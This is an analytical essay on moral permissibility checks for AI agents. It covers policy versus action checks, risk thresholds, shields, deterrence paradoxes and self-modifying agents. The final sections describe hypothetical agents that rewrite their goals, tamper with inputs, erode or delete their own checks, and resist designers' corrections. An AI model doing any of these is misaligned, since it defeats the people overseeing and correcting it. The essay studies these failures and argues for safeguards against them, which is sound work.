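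There are usually too many policies to test separately. With only 20 states and 5 actions, there are about 95 trillion ways to assign one action to each state. Svegliato and colleagues instead describe a policy by μ(s, a), the expected number of times the AI takes action a in state s, with later occasions discounted. The policy's value is the sum of μ(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions, where R is the expected reward. Further equations ensure that some policy could produce these values of μ. If the moral principle is also a linear condition on μ, linear programming can find the highest-value policy that the principle permits without listing the others.

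However, μ is zero for any situation that never arises in the model, so a test on these numbers doesn't cover what the AI would do there. If the engineer's model of Ruth's inbox contains no strangers, a policy of giving her bank details to any stranger who asks will pass the test.

Checking policies instead of individual actions still requires choosing a list of actions, because a policy can only assign actions on that list. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) gives the example of a power plant that can set its price low, normal or high. If the model includes only low and high, customers may pay more than necessary, because no policy in the model can charge the normal price.

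### Three moral theories for a self-driving car

Svegliato and colleagues encode simplified versions of three moral theories:

- **Divine command theory:** a policy passes if it has no chance of entering a forbidden state.
- **Prima facie duties**, W. D. Ross's theory that we have several basic duties, which can conflict: neglecting a duty incurs a penalty, and a policy passes if its expected total penalty stays within a set tolerance.
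- **Virtue ethics:** a policy passes if each of its actions matches what a moral exemplar did in the same state.

They tested these theories on a simulated car that had to cross a city. On each road, the car met heavy pedestrian traffic with a probability of 0.2 and light traffic otherwise. It could then drive at the speed limit, 10 miles per hour below it or 10 above it. With no moral test, it took the shortest route and always sped. The table shows how much each moral test added to the cost of three journeys, where cost reflects travel time.

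| Moral test | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid speeding | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Also forbid driving at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Imitate cautious drivers | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
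| Also imitate drivers who avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

The stricter prohibition and the imitation of cautious drivers add exactly the same travel time, because the fastest driving that either allows is at the speed limit when there are few pedestrians and below it when there are many. The test that added the most time nearly doubled the length of one journey by sending the car around the highways, the school and the college.

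Seven experts in planning and robotics then programmed the same moral requirements in two ways, by changing the car's reward and by using the duties framework. The car could never speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. It could speed in light traffic, or drive at the limit in heavy traffic, at most once per trip on average. Every policy made with the duties framework met these requirements and was as fast as possible, but most of those made by changing the reward broke the requirements or were slower than necessary. The experts needed an average of 24 minutes with the duties framework and 45 with the reward. However, the sample was small, and the main requirement was a limit on an expected total, which the duties framework is designed to express.

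*Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, a follow-up by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, extends the approach to theories that need an account of the moral community.

### Ranking policies when none passes

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) object that the 2021 system may find no acceptable policy. They instead rank policies using the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's method of "hypothetical retrospection", in which the decision-maker imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the decision was a mistake.

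In this version, an outcome counts against a policy if another policy could have led to something better and was the better choice given what the AI knew in advance, so bad luck alone doesn't count. A policy's "non-acceptability" is the probability of reaching outcomes that count against it, summed over all the moral theories in use. The AI chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

In their example, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbor Carla. If he waits, he has a 60 percent chance of dying in each of the next two hours, so his chance of surviving both is 16 percent. If he steals, there is a 60 percent chance that both live, a 15 percent chance that only Hal dies, a 15 percent chance that only Carla dies, and a 10 percent chance that both die. If each death is worth −10, the expected value is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for stealing.

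Stealing doesn't violate the utilitarian theory, but waiting violates it if Hal dies, which has a probability of 0.84. Stealing violates an absolute ban on theft whatever happens, so the probability of that violation is 1. If the two theories have equal rank, waiting scores 0.84 and stealing scores 1, so Hal should wait. Under the utilitarian theory alone, he should steal.

The scores also depend on how the designer ranks the theories. In a longer version of the case, the planner chose a policy with a non-acceptability of 0.109 when Hal's and Carla's interests had equal rank. When Hal's interests came first, it chose a policy with the same expected results for both of them as before, but with a non-acceptability of 0. When Carla's came first, it chose a policy that imposed no expected loss on her.

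This method always returns the least objectionable policy, which may still be wrong, so a permissibility check would need a cutoff as well as a ranking. Kolker and colleagues also let the designer set a budget, partly to stop an investment system from giving to charity until it goes bankrupt. The planner discards policies that exceed the budget before it compares the rest morally. The 2021 system applies the moral test first, and a policy must pass it whatever the cost. An AI restricted to permissible options couldn't use such a budget, because the only permissible policy might exceed it.

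### Two acts that pass only separately

Suppose Ruth's assistant could save time by sending her clients' files to an outside formatting service and by storing them with a new backup company. Each step has a 4 percent chance of causing a leak that does serious harm, and the two risks are independent. The check rejects anything with more than a 5 percent chance of serious harm.

| Policy | Chance of serious harm | Verdict |
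|---|---|---|
| Use neither company | 0% | approved |
| Use only the formatting service | 4% | approved |
| Use only the backup company | 4% | approved |
| Use both | 1 − 0.96² = 7.84% | rejected |

No fixed list of approved actions gives these verdicts. A list that includes both steps lets the assistant take both, and a list that omits one rules out that step even by itself. Lists of approved actions can replace a policy check only if every policy made by following one approved policy in some situations and another in others also passes. Here, combining the second and third policies this way gives the fourth, which fails.

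The check could keep a record, as with the running total for slack, and remove the backup company from the list once the assistant has used the formatting service. But a record doesn't help when the two acts belong to different possible futures. Suppose that either Ana or Ben will write tomorrow, with equal probability, and that a quick reply to either has an 8 percent chance of causing serious harm, while a slow reply is safe. A policy of replying quickly only to Ana has a risk of 0.5 × 8 = 4 percent and passes, as does a policy of replying quickly only to Ben. A policy of replying quickly to whoever writes has a risk of 8 percent and fails. If Ben writes, the record doesn't show how the assistant would have treated Ana, so the check has to examine the policy.

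These verdicts are questionable. The check approves an 8 percent risk to Ben's affairs because he might not have written. It also lets the assistant treat Ana and Ben differently for no reason. As Nashed and colleagues explain, one common definition of fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. A reply can't satisfy or violate that requirement by itself, so an engineer who wants the AI to be fair has another reason to check policies.

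Estimating the risk of a whole policy usually takes simulation. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes running each policy through many simulated futures and measuring how often it breaks a constraint and how bad its worst results are. A policy is admissible if both figures stay within limits set by the responsible institution, and the AI compares expected benefits only among admissible policies. This is a practical way to check a policy, but the limits must not be finer than the simulations can measure. With 100 simulations, an estimate of a 4 percent risk has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is too large to show that the risk is below 5 percent. With 10,000 simulations, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points.

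### Absolute prohibitions and risk

The 4 percent case is a version of an objection that Jackson and Smith raised in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Absolutists hold that some kinds of act, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever the consequences. Suppose a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. You don't know whether he is doing it on purpose, and he is innocent only if he isn't. How likely must his innocence be before the prohibition applies?

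*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) sets out three possible answers to how likely it must be that a person is innocent before the prohibition on killing the innocent applies. If any chance is enough, the prohibition forbids far too much, because almost every act might be of a forbidden kind. If only certainty is enough, the prohibition almost never applies. If the chance must exceed some threshold, such as 5 percent, you may shoot either of two skiers who each have a 4 percent chance of being innocent, but you may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent exceeds the threshold.

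Huemer thinks the third answer violates a plausible principle. If it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it should be right to do both. The principle doesn't apply when someone can defuse a bomb by cutting either of two wires but would set it off by cutting both, because cutting one wire is right only if she leaves the other alone. The two skiers don't affect each other in this way.

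An absolutist can reply that the threshold applies to everything the agent does, as in a policy check, so shooting the first skier makes it wrong to shoot the second. Huemer objects that this fails when there are many acts. Suppose the threshold is 5 percent and a court convicts only defendants whose chance of innocence is at most 0.005 percent, a thousandth of the threshold. If every defendant's chance is exactly 0.005 percent, the 1,026th conviction takes the total risk of punishing someone innocent above 5 percent, and the court has to stop. It is also unclear whose acts count. If each juror counts only their own past verdicts, two jurors at the same trial may need different standards of proof. If every juror counts everyone's, the standard rises toward certainty as the number of trials grows.

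Another reply limits the risk to each person instead of the total. A court may then convict millions of people as long as no defendant faces too high a risk of unjust punishment. In Huemer's counterexample, a soldier can end a just war in several ways, and the limit is 10 percent. The limit forbids him to shoot one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being a civilian. But it allows him to let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, which is certain to kill a million civilians, because each resident of the ten cities faces a risk of only 10 percent.

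*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) discusses proposals to ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. These proposals need a rule for dividing up the possibilities. Without one, an assistant that ignores chances below 1 percent could treat a 4 percent risk of a leak as five separate risks of 0.8 percent, one for each client whose files might leak, and ignore them all.

Huemer solves this by giving every moral reason a finite weight and multiplying it by the probability that the reason applies. Suppose a leak counts for −100 and each of the two companies saves Ruth time worth 5. Using one company, with its 4% chance of a leak, is worth 5 − 0.04 × 100 = 1. Using both is worth 2 if the expected harms add up, so using both is permitted, as is using either one alone. The drawback is that no prohibition is absolute, because a large enough benefit can outweigh any of them.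 An engineer who wants some firm limits has to accept either odd results for combinations of acts or a limit whose effect depends on how many acts it covers.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, combines these approaches. It lists a few absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints, which Anthropic intends for flagrant cases, where Claude knows it would be doing the forbidden thing or thinks this quite likely. In less certain cases, Claude is supposed to weigh everything relevant. This is a threshold view, but small risks below the threshold still count, so Claude can consider them together.

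### Policies that randomize

Reinforcement learning researchers often express limits on a whole policy as a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of states, actions, probabilities and rewards. The constrained version adds one or more quantities besides reward and sets an upper limit on the expected total of each. The duties test for the self-driving car has this form.

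The best policy in such a model may have to randomize. Suppose the assistant can do a job by a quick method, worth 10 with an 8 percent chance of causing serious harm, or by a safe method, worth 2 with no chance of causing it. If the risk of serious harm is limited to 5 percent, the assistant can't always use the quick method, so the best policy without randomization is to always use the safe one, which is worth 2. But if the assistant uses the quick method with probability 0.625, the risk is 0.625 × 8 = 5 percent, and the policy is worth 0.625 × 10 + 0.375 × 2 = 7.

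The car did the same. With a tolerance of 9, it sped on the first road with some probability when there were few pedestrians, and drove at or below the speed limit on later roads. A linear program of this kind with one moral limit always has a best policy that randomizes in at most one state.

Kolker and colleagues exclude random policies, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. It seems strange that tossing a coin could make a dangerous method permissible. If the coin selects the quick method, the risk is still 8 percent, and a check after the toss will reject the method. An AI could also keep tossing until the coin selects the quick method. Each toss would pass a separate check, even though the AI would be certain to use the quick method eventually. A check on the whole policy would count all the tosses and reject the policy.

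But randomizing can also make a policy fairer. If the assistant gives anyone who writes a 0.625 probability of a quick reply, Ana and Ben have the same chance, and the total risk is still 5 percent. This is a better use of the limit than always favoring one of them. Whether randomizing is acceptable depends on why the limit exists. If the limit is meant to control how much harm the system does overall, randomizing is acceptable. If it is meant to protect each client from high risks, it should apply to the action selected at random.

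### When vetoes on single actions are enough

Some moral rules don't need a policy check. If the rule is never to enter certain states, an engineer can enforce it with a shield, a module that blocks actions while the AI is running. The shield has to look ahead, and it can work out what to block in advance:

1. Mark every forbidden state as unsafe.
2. Mark any other state as unsafe if every action available there has some chance of leading to an unsafe state.
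3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more states.
4. In each remaining state, approve only the actions that have no chance of leading to an unsafe state.

If the AI starts in a safe state and takes only approved actions, it can never reach a forbidden state. Any other action may put it in an unsafe state, from which no policy can guarantee that it avoids forbidden states. So if the number of states is finite, the policies that obey the rule are exactly those that use only approved actions, and any mix of these policies also obeys it.

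Suppose Ruth's tax is due on Friday, and a rule requires her tax account to hold enough money that day to pay it. On Monday, the assistant considers paying Anton €200 from the account. The payment breaks no rule on Monday, so a veto that checks only the next step allows it. But if no other money is certain to arrive by Friday, the assistant may have no way to obey the rule. A shield that also checks later steps blocks the payment on Monday.

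Two of the three theories in the driving experiments, the one based on forbidden states and the one based on the exemplar's actions, give a list of approved actions for each state. The planner only has to avoid states where the list is empty. Only the duties test, which limits a total, requires examining the whole policy.

A rule that allows no chance of entering a forbidden state works for the car because the car fully controls its own speed. If the forbidden state were "hits a pedestrian", every drive would have some chance of entering it, and the shield would keep the car parked. This rule is the first of Huemer's three answers, and it has the result he predicts. Vetoes also can't ensure that something good eventually happens, so the assistant could postpone backing up Ruth's files forever.

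In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) handles these two kinds of duty separately. Her example is a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People may be standing on the bridge, and others may be drowning after falling into the water. The robot uses rules to derive obligations from such facts, and a "moral judge" corrects it when it misses an obligation or ranks two wrongly.

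The ban on pushing people off the bridge is a moral constraint. The architecture uses a shield to enforce it on each action, and doesn't test whole policies against a limit on total risk. The duty to rescue someone is a moral task that takes many steps, so the robot has a separate component trained to perform rescues.

The ranking of obligations can still override the constraint. Dargasz suggests that a robot that pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning could be reasoning soundly if it had learned to put rescue first. Many people would disagree. Either way, a shield that other duties can override no longer guarantees that nobody gets pushed.

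### Rules and exceptions

The choice between checking acts and checking policies resembles an old dispute between act consequentialists and rule consequentialists. Rule consequentialists hold that an act is permissible if the code of rules with the best outcome permits it.

J. J. C. Smart attacked rule consequentialism in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956). Smart thought that someone who cares about doing good has no reason to keep a generally useful rule when they know that breaking it would do more good, and he called keeping it in such cases "rule worship". He accepted the use of rules of thumb when there is no time to calculate or when the agent's judgment is likely to be biased.

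David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that the simplest kind of rule utilitarianism is no different in practice from act utilitarianism. If breaking promises does more good in some kind of case, then "keep your promises except in cases of that kind" is a better rule than "keep your promises". Adding every such exception gives rules that permit exactly the acts that act utilitarianism permits.

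In *Consequentialism*, Portmore credits Brad Hooker with the most influential reply. Hooker ranks codes by the good that would result if most people accepted them, rather than if everybody complied with them. Teaching a code to each new generation takes effort, and more of it when the code is complicated or demanding. People naturally favor their loved ones, for example, so it would take great effort to teach them to stop whenever they could do more good elsewhere. The best code therefore has fewer exceptions and sometimes forbids the act with the best outcome.

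Critics accuse rule consequentialists of incoherence, because their theory seems committed to maximizing the good but sometimes forbids doing so. Hooker replies that the theory doesn't rest on any such commitment, and that we should accept it because it is consistent and fits our considered moral convictions better than its rivals do.

Lyons's argument applies fully to policies in reinforcement learning, because a policy can assign a different action to every state and include exceptions without penalty. As the sum of gaps in the previous section showed, a maximizing check on policies approves the same conduct as a maximizing check on actions that assumes the AI will continue in the best way. The two checks approve different conduct when the rule limits a total, as with the 4 percent risks, or when the AI can't learn every exception.

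Suppose an engineer can train the assistant never to share Ruth's files without asking, or can add an exception for when sharing would clearly help. Sharing without asking would be right in 2 percent of cases and would do 20 units of good each time. But an assistant trained with the exception also shares files wrongly in 3 percent of the other cases, doing 30 units of harm each time. On average, the exception does 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 units of good and 0.98 × 0.03 × 30 ≈ 0.88 units of harm per case, so the rule is better without it.

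The assistant will sometimes keep to the rule when sharing would plainly be best, as Smart could point out. But the engineer can't install only the correct exceptions, and choosing the better of two available policies isn't rule worship. Whether an AI may itself adopt a rule that will later make it act wrongly is a question about decision procedures.

### One response for many people

An AI system that answers the public gives much the same response to everyone who sends the same message, so choosing a response means choosing a policy. In the constitution, Anthropic notes that Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to. It recommends that Claude imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a message in a given context, and ask which way of responding would be best overall. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, could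 use the answer to harm others. It can grant other requests even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefits are large.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot how to get into an email account without the password. Ten of them want to break into someone else's account, and the rest have locked themselves out of their own. Ruth is one of the honest 990. She lost her phone in the hospital, so she can't use the email provider's official recovery page, and she will lose an important contract if she can't get in today.

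| Response to everyone | 989 other honest users | Ruth | 10 intruders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain every method | 5 each | 50 | −1,000 each | −5,005 |
| Link to the official recovery page | 3 each | 0 | 0 | 2,967 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy is to link to the recovery page, but this is the wrong response for Ruth. If the chatbot knew the facts about her, a maximizing check on that one reply would require it to explain every method.

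Smart's objection doesn't apply here, because the chatbot doesn't know that Ruth is an exception. Given what it knows, explaining every method has an expected value of about −5 per message, so a check on single replies would also choose the recovery page. The two checks disagree about Ruth only if the check on replies uses the objective sense of permissibility, in which the doctor who doesn't know about her patient's allergy acts wrongly. No chatbot can reliably meet that standard when it talks to strangers.

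Ruth can say that she has lost her phone. Suppose the chatbot considers explaining every method to people who say this, which has a value of 50 for each honest sender and −1,000 for each intruder. If 1 percent of those who say it are intruders, the average value is 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 39.5, so the explanation passes a check on single replies. But once intruders learn that the excuse works, they may make up 10 percent of those who use it, and the average would fall to −55. A policy check should therefore include the people the policy will attract, not only today's senders.

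Scale also affects whether a policy stays within a limit on risk. Suppose a check allows at most a 5 percent chance of serious harm, and each of 1,000 replies has a 0.1 percent chance of causing it. Each reply passes when checked alone. If the risks are independent, however, the chance that at least one reply causes serious harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, so the policy fails the same check.

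The risks may not be independent. In the constitution, Anthropic points out that copies of the same Claude model have the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and their mistakes compound. In the extreme case, either all 1,000 replies cause harm, with a 0.1 percent chance, or none do. The expected number of harmful replies is still one, but the chance of any harm is now only 0.1 percent, so the policy passes. A limit on the chance of any harm can therefore allow a small risk of a disaster while ruling out a large risk of a single accident.

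Duffey's second limit catches this problem because it applies to the average loss in the worst cases, known as tail risk. In the worst 1 percent of cases, the independent replies harm about four people on average, and the correlated replies harm 100. An engineer who checks a policy for a system with many users should therefore limit the size of the worst outcomes as well as the chance that something goes wrong.

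## Checking the AI's future decision procedures

A check on decision procedures has to evaluate more than the actions a program recommends. Programs that recommend the same actions can still differ in speed and in how easily people can understand them. An AI that can edit its own code may also replace its programs, including the permissibility check itself.

### Good choices that come too late

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), argue that designers should look for the best program instead of the best action. They begin with perfect rationality, which requires an agent to follow the rule

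f_opt = argmax V(f, E), over all rules f

Here f gives an action for every history of observations, E is the set of environments the agent may face, V is the expected value of the results, and "argmax" picks out the f with the highest V. This standard ignores the limits of the computer running the agent. For example, searching every line of play to the end of the game would find the best move in chess, but a program that tried this would lose on time long before it finished.

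Their alternative is bounded optimality, which requires the agent to run the program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

Delay now counts against a program, because the world keeps changing while the machine computes.

Suppose a hospital robot has to decide what to do about a wheelchair rolling toward a staircase, and a decision after the deadline is worth nothing. The table lists three checks the robot could run, with quality and running times from an example by Russell and Subramanian. The last two columns show the expected value of each check if the deadline comes at 6 seconds, and if it comes at a random moment within 10 seconds.

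| Check | Quality of decision | Running time | Deadline at 6 seconds | Random deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Thorough | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 0 | 0.21 |

The thorough check makes the best decisions, but the medium check is the better program in both cases. The robot could also run a quick check first, then replace that verdict if a slower check finishes in time. In a simulated mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian found that the best sequence of neural networks did about 7 percent better than the best single network. They also describe a program that prepares for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds in turn. In their example, if this program runs on a machine four times as fast, it outperforms the best program for a random deadline.

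Evaluating programs also avoids a regress. The statistician I. J. Good proposed that each decision should take into account the time and effort spent thinking about it, but working out how much to think also takes computation, and may be harder than the original problem. A designer can work this out once, before the robot is deployed.

However, nobody can search all the programs a machine could run. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, and Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know which of them plays the best chess. A maximizing check on programs would therefore approve a program that nobody can identify. In practice, an engineer has to compare a few programs that someone has written, so the verdict again depends on which programs are on the list.

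The best available program will make some mistakes, as did the file-sharing rule, which was worth keeping because the assistant couldn't learn its exceptions reliably. The case is harder when a program is best because it would do something wrong on purpose.

### Being disposed to do wrong

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. A bluff would probably fail, because the nation's rival would learn of it through spies or leaks. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people.

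Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm, retaliation would add another 100, and a sincere disposition to retaliate would reduce the chance of an attack from 10 percent to 1 percent.

| Disposition | Chance of attack | Harm if attacked | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retaliate | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Retaliate if attacked | 1% | 200 | 2 |

A maximizing check on dispositions approves the second. But once an attack has happened, retaliating does 100 units of further harm and refraining does none, so a maximizing check on acts rejects retaliation.

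The result doesn't depend on these exact figures. With the same amounts of harm, the disposition to retaliate does less expected harm than never retaliating as long as it reduces the chance of attack below 5 percent. False alarms weaken the case for it. If the nation would retaliate by mistake in 8.1 percent of the cases where nobody attacked, the disposition would do slightly more expected harm than never retaliating.

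Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention to do something wrong. Most philosophers had assumed the opposite, because intentions usually matter only through the acts they lead to, but this intention also changes what the rival does. He assumes that an agent should maximize expected utility when the alternative risks enormous harm and serious injustice. To accommodate people who think some acts are always wrong, he applies this principle only where the risk of doing such an act is small.

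He also argues that a rational and morally good agent can't form the intention. Such an agent knows it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and a rational agent doesn't intend to act against reasons it accepts as conclusive. To form the intention, it would first have to corrupt itself, perhaps through a program of reeducation. Kavka thinks this could be the right thing to do, and that it could be wrong for an agent already corrupt enough to retaliate to reform.

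The nation could instead hand the decision to vengeful people or to a machine programmed to retaliate. An AI with a working check on acts can't serve as that machine. A rival who knew about the check would expect the AI not to retaliate, so the chance of attack would stay at 10 percent. To deter the attack, someone would have to disable the check for this one case.

An ordinary policy check may miss that the threat of retaliation can deter attacks. In a standard Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. The chance of attack would then be the same whether or not the AI's policy is to retaliate, and the check would reject the policy of retaliating. To evaluate a disposition that other people can predict, the engineer has to include their predictions in the model.

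### Whether approval carries over to the act

David Gauthier argued that it can be rational to carry out an intention that was rational to form. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he gives the example of two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would do better if they harvested together, but the farmer who gets help first is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing by helping in return. If he always does what is best for him at the time, his neighbor will foresee this and refuse to help.

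Something similar could happen to Ruth's assistant. Suppose Anton's help this week would do 5 units of good, but he will give it only if the assistant takes over some of his work next week. Returning the favor would do 1 unit more harm than good, because Ruth's clients would have to wait. A maximizing check would therefore reject it next week. If Anton knows how the check works, he won't help this week, and the arrangement's net 4 units of good will be lost.

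Gauthier's solution is to evaluate whole courses of action. The first farmer can't sincerely promise to help while planning not to, so the best course he can choose is to accept help and return it. His reason for returning it is that this is part of the course he chose. A check built on this idea would approve of the assistant doing Anton's work, even though doing it has a value of −1 when the time comes.

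According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier's 1984 theory counted it as rational to carry out both promises of this kind and deterrent threats, while his 1994 theory counted only the promises. An important difference is that the farmer has already benefited from his promise by the time he has to keep it, whereas the nation has to carry out its threat only after the threat has failed.

*Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) rejects Gauthier's inference in both cases. Parfit thinks it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. In one example, a robber threatens to kill Parfit's children unless Parfit opens his safe. Parfit takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threatening him becomes pointless. While drugged, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug is rational, but burning the manuscripts does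 him no good and is irrational.

Gauthier at one point replied that nobody has to stick to a disposition once it is known to have made their life worse. Parfit imagines being on an island with someone who keeps threatening to set off a bomb. He makes himself disposed to ignore all threats, and this once saves his life. Later the other person threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. The disposition has made Parfit's life better overall, so on Gauthier's revised view he should still keep the coconut, even though he will die.

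Gauthier also argued that his theory must be correct because people who accepted it would do better. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that this argument relies on the ordinary theory of self-interest to show that people should replace that theory. If the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, since the two conflict. If the ordinary theory is false, its recommendation carries no weight. David Lewis similarly holds in *Devil's Bargains* that committing oneself to evil behavior may be good without making the behavior good.

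Parfit and Lewis seem right about retaliation, because the attack has already happened and the nation can no longer prevent it. But on their view, an AI that may perform only permissible acts cannot make the threat, and in the earlier example this raises expected harm by 8 units. The loss with Anton is easier to avoid, because many moral theories already include a rule against breaking promises, while few include a duty to carry out wrongful threats. An engineer can add the rule about promises, and the check will then approve doing Anton's work.

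### Judging acts, motives and procedures together

Portmore notes that consequentialists can rank the outcomes of acts, codes of rules or sets of motives. Global consequentialism applies this ranking directly to everything, including decision procedures. On this view, the right act is the one with the best outcome, and the same goes for motives and decision procedures. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith defended this view in *Global Consequentialism* (2000), and Kagan defended a similar one in *Evaluative Focal Points* (2000).

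These verdicts can conflict. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes Clare, who gives her child a small benefit when she could have given a stranger a much larger one. Her act is wrong by consequentialist standards. But she acts from love for her child, and it would also be wrong for her to lose that love, because losing it would do more harm than this one act.

Critics object that global consequentialism gives Clare no guidance, because it requires her to have the best motive and do the best act, and she may be unable to do both. Defenders can reply that the theory evaluates motives and acts separately, and that someone choosing between acts needs only the evaluation of acts. This reply works for Clare if she can help the stranger and still love her child, but it doesn't help an engineer who must install one program when the best program would sometimes choose a wrong act.

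Bart Streumer argues in *Can Consequentialism Cover Everything?* (2003) that consequentialism can cover only things that belong to a combination an agent can bring about. Before any attack, an engineer can give an AI the disposition to retaliate, together with whatever acts follow from it, or leave the disposition out. The first combination has an expected harm of 2 and the second 10. The engineer can't choose an AI that deters attacks as the first would but doesn't retaliate if attacked.

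If the AI can still refrain after an attack, refraining is the only option that passes the check. Otherwise, there is no choice left for the check to evaluate. The engineer therefore has to decide in advance whether the check can still veto actions after an attack. Bostrom's instruction to take only permissible actions requires this veto, even where an AI without it would do less harm on average.

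### Which agents keep their goals

An AI that can rewrite itself chooses its future decision procedure as well as its next action. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this by giving each action two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function (a numerical statement of the agent's goal) that the agent will use at the next step.

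They compare three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent scores future events by whatever goal it will have at the time. An ignorant agent uses its present goal but assumes that it will go on following its present policy. A realistic agent also uses its present goal, but predicts what its modified self would do. It values an action a as follows:

Q(a) = expected value of u + γV(π′)

Here u is the next result's score under the AI's present goal, γ is the discount factor, π′ is the policy that the action installs, and V(π′) is the value of following that policy, still measured by the present goal.

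Suppose Ruth's assistant scores each day from 0 to 1 by how well it handles her correspondence. It expects to score 0.6 every day, and γ is 0.9. It could rewrite its goal so that every day scores 1. It would still do today's work, but from tomorrow it would neglect the inbox and score only 0.2 a day by its original goal.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|
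| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 2.4 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that these results are general. A hedonistic agent always has an optimal choice in rewriting its goal to give every outcome the top score. An ignorant agent is indifferent between modifying itself and not, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will keep choosing optimally by its original goal under every policy it later adopts. It may still change its code in ways that preserve this, for example to run faster.

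The theorem covers only the situations the agent reaches, so the agent may still adopt a policy that would act badly in a situation it is certain to avoid. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. And it doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its inputs. A chess program, for example, could make the board show wins that never happened.

A permissibility check should therefore evaluate a proposed modification as a realistic agent would, by predicting what the modified AI will do and judging the results by the present moral standard. This makes the check actualist about the AI's successors.

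### Whether a check may approve its own removal

A check that applies prohibitions only to the next act may approve its own removal without any calculation. Deleting a program isn't a lie, so the rule "Never lie" allows an AI assistant to delete the check that enforces it and then lie freely. A check on plans would reject a plan to delete the check and then lie, but the assistant might decide to lie only after the check is gone.

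A test of consequences requires predicting how the AI would behave afterward. Suppose the check delays Ruth's correspondence, which does 1 unit of harm a day, and without the check the assistant has some daily chance of sending a message that does 50 units of harm. The test permits removing the check if that chance is below 2 percent. If the assistant estimates the chance at 1 percent, it expects removal to reduce harm by 0.5 units a day. If the true chance is 5 percent, removal will instead increase harm by an average of 1.5 units a day, and no check will remain to stop the harmful messages. The bias that Blandfort and Pawar found in language models' predictions about themselves would make an assistant more likely to underestimate the chance in this way.

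Slack allows a check to be removed gradually. Suppose a check has a slack of 1, and an AI uses half its slack on average. With a slack of 2, the AI would use 1 on average, so a replacement check with that slack passes the old check. A slack of 4 then passes the new check in the same way, and after ten replacements the slack is 1,024. An engineer can prevent this by judging every replacement by the original slack, under which a slack of 4 would fail.

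But a check that protects its original standard can also protect any mistakes in that standard. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent given the wrong goal will resist its designers' attempts to change that goal. Suppose Ruth's assistant values speed too highly and an engineer wants to correct this. The corrected assistant will do worse by the assistant's present values. If the assistant can block the engineer with little loss by those values, a maximizing check that uses them will approve blocking and reject cooperation. Similarly, an agent that is supposed to revise its goal as it learns may prefer to stop learning.

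One solution is to treat changes by the AI differently from changes by the people responsible for it. The check could forbid the AI from modifying the check without permission and from interfering when authorized people modify it. Similarly, in its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude not to influence its own training or values in ways that those responsible for it would prohibit, and wants this commitment to hold even if Claude's other moral reasoning seems to count against it.

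This rule has drawbacks. It would stop an AI from disabling its check even when doing so would deter an attack, and it would let authorized people make a good check worse. But the check is meant to test the AI's own judgment, so that judgment is a poor basis for deciding whether the check is still needed. Despite its drawbacks, the rule seems worthwhile while engineers have no better way to verify an AI's moral judgment.

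### Trusting a successor

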